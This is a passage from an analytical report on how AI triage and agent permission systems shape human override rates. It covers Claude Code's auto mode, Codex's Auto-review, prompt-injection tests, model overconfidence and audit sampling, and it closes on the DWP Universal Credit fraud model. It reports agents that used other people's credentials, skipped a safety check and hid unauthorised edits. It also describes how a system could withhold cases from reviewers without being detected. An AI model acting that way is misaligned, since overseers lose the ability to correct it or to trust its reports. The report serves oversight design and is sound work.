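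However, reading a command is a different task from searching an image, and Anthropic's study did not vary how often danger appeared, since every session had one planted command. The low catch rate early on could come from rarity, hard-to-read prompts or testers who didn't care. The decline in the catch rate over a session suggests habituation, in which people pay less attention to something the more often they see it.

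Some developers report becoming habituated to permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Tools that use past approvals to decide when to stop asking could make this mistake.

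Code review records show a similar trend. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from each reviewer's first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, but they did not measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible.

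People who read fewer approval prompts can still supervise an agent closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped checking individual actions and started watching the work as a whole. An override rate based on prompts would not count their interruptions.

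Reducing the number of prompts can't solve automation bias. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described in 1999, people with a usually reliable automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for people without the aid. A user of auto mode might likewise assume that nothing is wrong when no prompt appears.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people respond to different kinds of routing. The 113 participants, none of them software workers, supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. One group approved or denied every action. Another group saw only ten, including all seven overreaching ones, because a model had already allowed eight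 harmless actions.

Removing the harmless prompts did not help. People who saw every prompt blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those who saw the shorter list blocked 53.9%. The groups had 34 and 44 people, so the difference could easily be chance. Overreach was also common in both lists (39% and 70% of prompts), so the result is weak evidence about what happens when one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. Both catch rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the people, the tasks and the wording of the prompts differed too.

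A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. After adjustment, the rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach overall. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study can't isolate the reason, because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and the study compares whole designs.

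### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can write a plan for the user to approve before it makes any changes. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. The same users can therefore look careless or demanding depending on what the software asks them to approve.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval screens across AI agents and finds that prompts for single commands give users the least information. These prompts often show one line of code, while a plan describes what the agent intends to do and a file comparison shows each change. A command that runs a script may look routine even if the script deletes files.

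But users probably reject many plans because they want a different design, not because they caught an error. The button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell Claude what to change. Users must also reject many commands that aren't dangerous. If they caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% and rejected nothing else, a 3% rejection rate would mean about 22% of all proposed commands were dangerous, which is hard to believe.

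Suppose users see 1,000 single-action prompts and 100 plans in a month. At Anthropic's rates, they reject 30 actions and 39 plans, or 6.3% of everything they review. Auto mode then removes 900 of the action prompts. If users judge the rest as before, they reject three actions and 39 plans, and the rate rises to 21% even though users are no more careful and the agent is no worse.

Auto mode changes which actions users see, so they would not judge the remaining action prompts as they did before. Most routine commands no longer need approval. Users still see actions that their own rules require them to approve, a few that the software always requires approval for, and actions that follow repeated blocks. The rejection rate for single actions could plausibly rise, or fall if most of the repeated blocks were the classifier's mistakes.

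What counts as an override also depends on the mode. In Manual mode, a user overrides the agent by denying its action. In auto mode, a user overrides the classifier by approving an action it blocked. A user who denies that action agrees with the classifier, so a dashboard that counted denials in both modes would mix overrides with agreements.

The people who see prompts also change. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, so those still using Manual mode may be unusually cautious or work on unusually sensitive systems. Even the fall from 7% to 3% between March and August, mostly before auto mode became the default, is hard to interpret because more users were writing allow rules, some had already moved to auto mode, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

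### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, routes actions by where they take effect. It runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that normally lets it read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. For actions outside it, a system called Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a second Codex agent decide whether to approve them instead of the user.

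| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, actions that narrow user rules allow | Actions that the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions |
| After a block | The agent looks for a safer way | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
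| Limit on blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts return | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews, then the agent stops |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation from May, the limits in the last column apply within a single turn, meaning the agent's work on one request. A user can approve one exact action that the reviewer denied. That approval covers a single retry, which the reviewer checks again and can still deny.

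*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials, the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, the user would have had to review all 720, so auto-review cuts the share of actions that people review from 7.2% to 0.03%.

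OpenAI tested Auto-review on actions that users had approved in real work, and it approved 99.1% of them. This shows that Auto-review rarely blocks actions users would approve, but it is weak evidence that its decisions are right. Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands without fully understanding them. If some of those approvals were mistakes, the test counted repeating them as a success.

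OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% in March, but it was tested on real incidents, so the two figures don't show which system is better.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs ran auto mode and Auto-review on the same material. It measured how often hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads led to harmful actions. For each of three Claude models in auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models rather than the reviewers, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models even with permission checks bypassed. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewer appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.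 OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Auto-review checks only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, so an agent can still damage files inside it. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to extend the sandbox to cover safe, common work. That would reduce the number of reviews and probably raise the share that the reviewer denies, since routine requests would no longer reach it. In OpenAI's example, only three of 10,000 actions reach the user, so a different answer to one of them would change the human override rate by 33 percentage points.

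## When the AI system controls its own threshold

People chose the alert caps at U.S. Bank and raised the threshold for removing posts at Meta. Fewer cases can also reach reviewers without anyone deciding that they should, because the AI system produces the scores that the threshold is applied to. This can happen in four ways, listed from most to least evidence: an update can shift the scores, a model can overestimate its own accuracy, training can reward a system for not escalating cases to people, and a system could in principle withhold cases on purpose.

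### A new model behind an old threshold

Sift, a fraud-detection company, scores online transactions from 0 to 100, and each customer picks a threshold above which to block an order or send it to a review queue. Sift retrains its models often to keep up with new fraud. Dadok (2018) explains in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* that a new model can be better at separating fraud from legitimate orders and still disrupt a customer's operations. If it gives most orders slightly lower scores, more of them bypass the queue, even though the customer hasn't changed the threshold.

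An update that moves every score by a similar amount has the same effect as moving the threshold. As in the four-band example, a shift that sends fewer cases to people lowers the override rate per decision and raises the rate per reviewed case. If the update also changes the order of the cases, either rate can rise or fall.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such shifts in small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the classifier or threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by half or more in only one. Most of the large shifts would therefore have sent people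 more cases, so the study is better evidence that the share of cases sent to review drifts than that it shrinks.

The usual quality test measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, so its result doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. In the first phase of the study, a check based on this ranking detected about 2% of the damaging shifts. A check that estimated the new flag rate from stored harmless prompts detected 92%, with false alarms on about 10% of the harmless shifts.

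Customers don't always choose when a model is updated. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration. The supplier can do some of that recalibration. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco that rescales each release so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-alarm rate. A score of 0.5 always means that one in 1,000 harmless cases would score at least that high. On card payments, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets for false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The share of harmful cases flagged can still change between releases, which Berlin treats as a separate question of detection quality.

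Rescaling also can't help cases that have dropped in the ranking. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) describes an update after which an alert list included 38.4% of the patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But patients without laboratory results fell behind those who had them, which a hospital tracking only the overall figure would have missed. When the researchers gave patients without results their previous share of the list, it included 18.7% of those in this group who were admitted, close to the 18.8% after ordinary retraining. The overall figure fell only to 38.1%.

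### Asking a model how sure it is

A language model often has no separate risk score, so an organisation may ask it to state its confidence or let it decide when to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out how overconfidence changes the threshold, using a version of the earlier cost rule in which the person is always right. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. A model that overestimates its chances by 15 percentage points escalates only when its real chance is below 60%.

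DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and ratings of toxic comments. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The researchers also told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, so they tended to escalate however accurate the prediction was. An organisation that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its effective threshold by 38 percentage points without editing its instructions.

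GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was close on average (80%, against a true 78%) but far off in some conditions. It was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments, so the model could escalate too many loan cases and too few comments. Instructions help somewhat. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating and gave it more room to reason, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

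The best large models can be well calibrated on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the average squared gap between their stated probability and the result. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among four answers and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, and Opus 4.6 was if anything underconfident. Five models scored worse than 0.1875. Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

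Long tasks are harder for AI systems to judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely the finished code was to work. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Across all the prompting methods they tried, 62% of predictions about failed tasks were 70% or higher, so sending only predictions below 70% to human review would have let most failures through.

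An overconfident model sends a smaller share of cases to review, so the override rate per decision falls. The rate per reviewed case depends on whether the model's confidence still ranks cases roughly correctly. In Kaddour and colleagues' standard test, confidence was higher for a successful task than for a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A review queue selected by such confidence scores is close to a random sample, so reviewers would override at about the AI's overall failure rate at any threshold.

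If an AI system ranked cases more accurately by how likely it was to be wrong, more of the cases it sent to reviewers would contain errors, and the override rate would rise. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then attempt 87 of them. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it failed to settle, the model had given the settled one the higher chance about 71% of the time.

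An agent can also skip the question altogether. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. Some gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that didn't define quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions that targeted a real gap. With all the information supplied, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they did far worse:

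| Model | Database tasks solved | Gaps resolved by asking | Software tasks solved | Gaps resolved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.3% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.3% | 22.7% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | 59.2% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.3% | 61.2% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway. Trinh and colleagues built the tasks so that guessing would almost never succeed, so the figures don't show how often agents guess wrongly in ordinary work. Newer models may also ask more often. But when an agent guesses, the case never reaches a person, so neither override rate includes it.

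### Rewarding a system for leaving people alone

Users dislike interruptions, and managers may treat overrides as mistakes, so a developer might train a system to cause fewer of both. Suppose the training measure gives a penalty of $a$ for each escalation and $b$ for each override, but none for an unreviewed error, because nobody recorded it. If $p$ is the chance that a decision is wrong and $h$ is the catch rate, escalating a case adds an average penalty of $a + phb$. Keeping the case adds no penalty, so a system that never escalates gets a perfect score. The earlier cost rule avoids this because it penalizes errors whether or not anyone notices them.

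A minimum number of reviews would not solve the problem, because the system could meet it by escalating cases that reviewers will uphold. In the four-band example, a system that had to escalate 15,000 cases would take them all from band A. Reviewers would override 60 of them, or 0.4%, and the override rate per decision would be 0.06%. About 3,040 errors would go uncorrected, compared with 1,260 when reviewers saw bands C and D.

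Trinh and colleagues guarded against a version of this when they trained a model to ask better questions. Their reward was 0.3 for a question that targeted a real gap and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. If $q$ is the chance that a question is relevant, asking pays when

$$0.3q - 0.1(1-q) > 0$$

which means $q$ has to be above 25%. Below that, silence earns more. They therefore added a reward at the end of each task for the share of gaps found, with nothing for an agent that found none, to prevent the model from learning not to ask at all. The trained model asked more relevant questions, resolved more gaps and solved more tasks, including in the kind of work it had not trained on. This shows that rewards can change how often a model asks. It isn't evidence that a deployed system has learned silence from a bad reward.

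Learning to defer can also reduce human review for a good reason, such as a drop in the expert's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and keeps more cases when the expert tires. In a simulation based on one real annotator's accuracy over time, tracking raised the share of images classified correctly from 90.4% with ordinary deferral to 93.7%. But Mou and colleagues warn that taking cases from a less reliable expert can weaken human oversight if the model is wrong. The system also learns about the expert only from the cases it hands over, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

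Their method relies on someone later verifying whether the expert was right. An organisation without that information might instead judge reviewers by how often they agree with the AI. Reviewers who correctly overrode the AI would then look unreliable, and more of the cases would go to reviewers who approved everything, which would lower the override rate. Retraining on the reviewers' decisions, as in the content moderation example, would reinforce the pattern.

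### Formal and real authority

A system that withheld cases on purpose would go further, keeping a case from people because it had information suggesting they would reverse the decision.

Economists have studied how a subordinate can gain this kind of power over a superior who keeps the right to overrule. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a manager has the right to choose a project, but she and her subordinate each have to find out what the options are worth. With probability $E$ she learns enough to choose for herself. If she doesn't but the subordinate does, which has probability $e$, she accepts his recommendation because she has nothing better to go on. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

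$$(1-E) \times e$$

Suppose a reviewer has time to learn the facts in 20% of the cases in the queue, and the AI system has the relevant information in 95%. The system in effect decides 76% of the cases, although the reviewer may overrule any of its decisions. Giving the reviewer more cases lowers $E$ and increases the system's share. Aghion and Tirole say that overload and urgency are among the things that affect a subordinate's real authority. In their account, this authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control, and the loss of control matters less when both sides want the same thing.

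A triage system can have an advantage that this subordinate lacks. The manager knows there is a project to choose, whereas a reviewer who never receives a case doesn't know there was a decision to overrule.

The override rates would not reveal the withholding. If the system sent reviewers correct decisions in place of the withheld cases, both rates would fall, just as they would if the AI had improved.

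### What the laboratories have reported

Anthropic's 2026 reports describe models that exceeded their authority and, more rarely, hid what they had done. Besides the agent that began deleting shared branches, the company's March account of auto mode describes one that searched for other credentials after a login error, and one that retried a deployment with an option to skip a failed safety check. The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model used another user's access token instead of asking the person it was working for to log in. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview reports rare cases in which earlier versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. In one case, the model edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history.

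None of these incidents involved a model changing an escalation threshold or steering cases away from reviewers because it expected them to disagree. The skipped safety check comes fairly close, because the agent removed a step that would have stopped its work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes another fairly close case, in which a user said that a coding agent that was supposed to edit only one folder had apparently given itself write access elsewhere. Wider access can mean that an agent asks for approval less often. But this is one person's account, and the agent may only have been trying to finish the task.

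The incidents make deliberate withholding plausible but don't show that it happens. The absence of reports is only weak evidence against it, because nobody examines most of the cases a system keeps. Overconfidence could also occur without any intent to mislead. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models encode usable information about their own accuracy, but that the confidence they state follows an almost unrelated internal signal. A model could therefore contain evidence that its answer is wrong and still report high confidence.

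### Taking the routing out of the system's hands

Much of this control exists only if the same system does the work and chooses what people see. An organisation can have a separate classifier make that choice, as the designers of auto mode did. It can also set fixed rules that send some cases to people whatever the AI's confidence, such as every claim above a certain amount. And it can record every threshold change, and who approved it, in a log the AI system can't write to. A system that can't change its threshold or choose which cases people see has far less opportunity to withhold cases from them.

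These measures still leave gaps. A fixed rule about large claims protects little if the AI misreads the amount on the invoice. A log of threshold changes would not record a model update like those that Shire and Kim studied, because the threshold did not change. Their classifiers were separate from the language model but depended on its activations, so replacing the model changed the classifiers' scores.

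A separate model can also share the first one's blind spots. Kaddour and colleagues asked models from three companies to predict success before work started. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so all three were wrong on about three-quarters of all tasks. Gemini's average predicted chance of success was 99%, so when the models agreed, they were mostly predicting success.

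Changing the instructions helped more than adding models did. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating its chance of success, all three agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. That accuracy is still poor, but the disagreements give an organisation a reason to send those tasks to a person.

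## How to find out what the routing hides

Two AI models can miss the same errors, and so can an AI system and the people who review its decisions. Auditors therefore have to pick cases at random, not by a score, a complaint or a reviewer's doubt. They need one sample from the decisions nobody reviewed and another from the decisions that reviewers upheld. Auditors decide each case without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided, and the organisation counts how many of the original decisions were wrong.

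The sample of unreviewed cases extends below-threshold testing by drawing from all the cases the system did not send to reviewers. Before it abandoned its tests, U.S. Bank had sampled only the activity just under its thresholds. The sample of decisions that reviewers upheld measures the errors they miss.

### Applying both samples to the four-band example

When reviewers see bands C and D, 800 errors remain among the 85,000 unreviewed decisions (0.94%) and 460 among the 13,160 that reviewers upheld (3.5%). Any of three changes could cut the override rate per decision from 1.84% to 0.92%. For each change, the table gives the resulting true error rates, the number of errors auditors should expect in samples of 1,000, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fits such a count).

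| Change | Wrong among unreviewed decisions | Expected in 1,000 | Wrong among upheld decisions | Expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 9 (0.5–1.7%) | 3.5% | 35 (2.5–4.8%) |
| The AI's errors halve | 0.47% | 5 (0.2–1.2%) | 1.6% | 16 (1.0–2.6%) |
| The catch rate halves | 0.94% | 9 (0.5–1.7%) | 9.8% | 98 (8.1–11.8%) |
| Inflated scores keep half of C and D from review | 2.1% | 21 (1.4–3.2%) | 3.5% | 35 (2.5–4.8%) |

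A better AI lowers the error rate among both upheld and unreviewed decisions. Careless reviewers raise it only among upheld decisions, and inflated scores only among unreviewed ones.

An organisation that audited only its reviewers could still mistake a change in triage for a better AI. In an earlier example, a retrained triage system filled most of the queue with easy band B cases and produced the same number of reviews and the same override rates as a better AI. The error rate among upheld decisions would also be the same, at 1.6%. But 2.3% of unreviewed decisions would be wrong, almost five times the rate with the better AI.

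That example also shows why the error rate among upheld decisions doesn't measure care by itself: an easy queue contains fewer errors to miss. The catch rate allows for this. If $O$ is the number of overrides, $U$ the number of upheld decisions and $u$ the share of those that are wrong, then

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{O}{O + uU}$$

At the start this is 1,840 out of 2,300, or 80%. With careless reviewers it is 920 out of 2,300, or 40%. Samples of 1,000 would give estimates of roughly 74–85% and 36–45%, so auditors could tell the two cases apart. The formula holds only if every override was right. If reviewers sometimes reverse correct decisions, auditors also need a sample of overrides.

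The unreviewed sample is less informative because it contains few errors. Nine errors in 1,000 are consistent with anything from about 400 to 1,450 errors among the 85,000 decisions. Auditors would have to check about 5,000 cases before the change and 5,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.94% to 0.47%. Detecting the rise to 2.1% would take about 1,700 each time.

### Unequal samples and samples with no errors

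Auditors may want to examine some kinds of case more heavily, such as large claims or a band they distrust. They can do this without distorting the total if they weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is that chance for case $i$,

$$\text{estimated number of errors} = \sum_{\text{errors found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose the auditors check 400 of the 60,000 decisions in band A and 600 of the 25,000 in band B. Each audited case represents 150 decisions in band A and about 42 in band B. The auditors should find about two errors in A and 12 in B, which gives an estimated total of 2 × 150 + 12 × 41.7, or 800 errors. Without the weights, 14 errors in 1,000 cases would give an estimated error rate of 1.4% instead of 0.94%.

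With this design, auditors examine twice as many band B cases as they would with a plain random sample, but the estimate of the total hardly improves because each error they find in band A now counts as 150. Finding two more of these errors by chance would add 300 to the estimate. Every case must also have some chance of selection, since weighting can't correct for a group that auditors never sample.

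The 400 cases from band A would contain no errors about 13% of the time, even though 300 of the band's decisions are wrong. The rule of three applies to such samples: if $n$ random cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. This limit comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$, the error rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors. An error-free sample of 400 is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.75%. For a sample of 1,000, the limit is 0.3%, which would be 255 errors among the 85,000 unreviewed decisions. Showing that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong would take about 30,000 cases without an error.

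### Random audits of public payments

Audits on this scale are routine for some public spending. Medicare's Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) programme randomly samples tens of thousands of traditional Medicare claims a year, with some types sampled more heavily. Its staff ask doctors and suppliers for the patients' records and check each claim against Medicare's rules. Software pays most Medicare claims without anyone reading the records, so the sample includes decisions that no person had examined.

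For 2024, CERT estimated improper payments at 7.66% of spending, or about \$31.7 billion. This isn't a fraud rate, because CERT counts a payment as improper if the provider doesn't send adequate records, even if the patient needed the treatment and received it. An insurer that audited its software this way would have to decide whether a missing document makes a decision wrong. The same question arises when an appeal succeeds because of new evidence.

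The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates fraud and error by sampling five or six benefits a year. For 2025–26 this sampling covered 91% of benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The results show how a changing mix affects an overall rate. Overpayments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending on it, but the rate for all benefits fell only from 3.3% to 3.2%. This was partly because Universal Credit, which has one of the highest overpayment rates, grew from 22.3% to 25.7% of benefit spending. If its share had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3.0%.

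### Override rates on a fixed mix

The same calculation works for override rates. An organisation chooses a base period, records the share $s_k$ of reviewed cases in each category, and applies those shares to the override rates $o_k$ of every later period:

$$\text{fixed-mix override rate} = \sum_k s_k^{\text{base}}\, o_k$$

A hypothetical insurer's reviewers override 6% of decisions on travel claims and 22% on injury claims. In January, 40% of the claims they review concern injuries and the rest concern travel, so the overall override rate is 12.4%. By June, only 20% concern injuries, and the overall rate is 9.2%. Recalculated with January's mix, June's rate is still 12.4%, so the change in mix explains the whole fall. Kitagawa's method splits the change between two periods into a part due to the mix and a part due to the override rates for each type of claim. Recalculating every month's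 rate with the same mix gives managers a series they can follow.

Like Kitagawa's method, a fixed mix can't correct for changes inside a category, such as the hardest injury claims no longer reaching people.

Control-group referrals avoid this problem. They are cases drawn at random from all decisions and added to the reviewers' queue beside those the system selected, so moving the threshold can't change the mix of cases in the control group. In the four-band example, reviewers would override 2.48% of them both before and after scores became inflated. That rate would halve if the AI made half as many errors or if reviewers caught half as many. If the override rate falls in the queue but stays steady in the control group, the routing is probably the cause. The comparison works only if reviewers treat both groups alike, which is easier if they can't tell them apart.

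### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP runs a review queue on this principle. People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance, which they repay later, to cover their costs until the first regular payment. DWP once checked every claimant's circumstances in person before paying an advance, but applications later moved online. In 2020, the National Audit Office reported that the online service had attracted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. DWP introduced a machine-learning model in 2021 as one of several responses (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

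DWP's model for Universal Credit advances estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or refuses the advance. If the model's flag counts as its decision, the employee overrides it by approving the request. The fairness assessment in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that requests no fraud control had flagged were typically paid the same day, and requests that staff approved after a referral typically took one day longer.

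Employees receive high-risk and control-group referrals together. According to the transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, they see no risk rating and aren't told that the model produced the referral. DWP describes mixing the referrals as a safeguard against human bias. Hiding the rating should reduce automation bias in particular.

The control group also lets DWP compare the model with random selection. In 2024–25, the share of cases in which staff found fraud was 2.9 times as high among the model's referrals as in the random sample. Careless reviews would not necessarily distort this ratio, because it would stay the same if staff missed half the fraud in both groups.

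DWP says the control group combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the group were high-risk requests and DWP applied no weights, the group's fraud rate would be at least half the model's, so the model could never appear more than twice as good as the group. A ratio of 2.9 is therefore possible only if DWP weighted the results or drew the same fraction of each kind of request, and DWP doesn't explain in the assessment which it did.

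If the control group does represent all requests, the ratio can show how much fraud the model finds:

$$\text{share of fraud referred} = 2.9 \times \text{share of requests referred}$$

A model that referred 10% of requests would find 29% of the fraud, and one that referred 1% would find about 3%. But the scale of the model's use is withheld from the transparency record, so readers can't do this calculation from the record alone.

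In a letter to Parliament, Schofield (2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*), then the department's most senior official, wrote that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests identified by the model in three years, saving less than £5 million. That is about 2,300 rejections a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. If staff rejected one in ten of the model's referrals (an invented figure), the model referred about 1.7% of requests and found about 5% of the fraud that staff would have recognised. Other controls may have stopped much more fraud.

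Schofield also wrote that DWP had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent advance requests. DWP inferred the amount from wider statistics, which put fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. The control group shows that the model beats random selection, but this range is too wide to show how much fraud the model misses.

#### Who gets referred, and how often correctly

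The 2025 assessment compared groups on how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely staff were to refuse a referred request. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff then refuse the request.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
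| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For people aged 66 and over, the ratios were 49.24 and 0.23, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is hard to defend. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were just over half as likely to be correct. DWP acknowledged that for some ages the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. DWP still judged concerns about discrimination to be minimal, because a person makes every decision and the delay is short.

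Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as referrals of UK nationals. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so their requests were also more than twice as likely to be referred and then approved. Honest applicants in two groups can therefore face different chances of being checked even when referrals are equally accurate for both.

The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but those referrals were only a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP counts this as a good result because both ratios are below 1, even though they are far apart. As with police searches, a lower success rate doesn't prove that the model applied a lower threshold to couples, but it is a reason to check whether it did.

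All these figures depend on staff judgement. If staff wrongly refuse an honest applicant, the assessment counts the referral as correct. Neither the assessment nor the transparency record describes anyone re-examining the requests that staff approved or refused. DWP therefore has something close to the unreviewed sample but, on this evidence, no upheld sample.

#### What DWP has kept secret

DWP redacted 17 fields of the transparency record, including the datasets and the quantity of data, under an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. Its argument has some force, since fraudsters could use a list of the model's inputs to avoid detection, but how the number of referrals would help them is less clear.

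The assessment tested only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few of the people referred had answered the questions about the others. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP might have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

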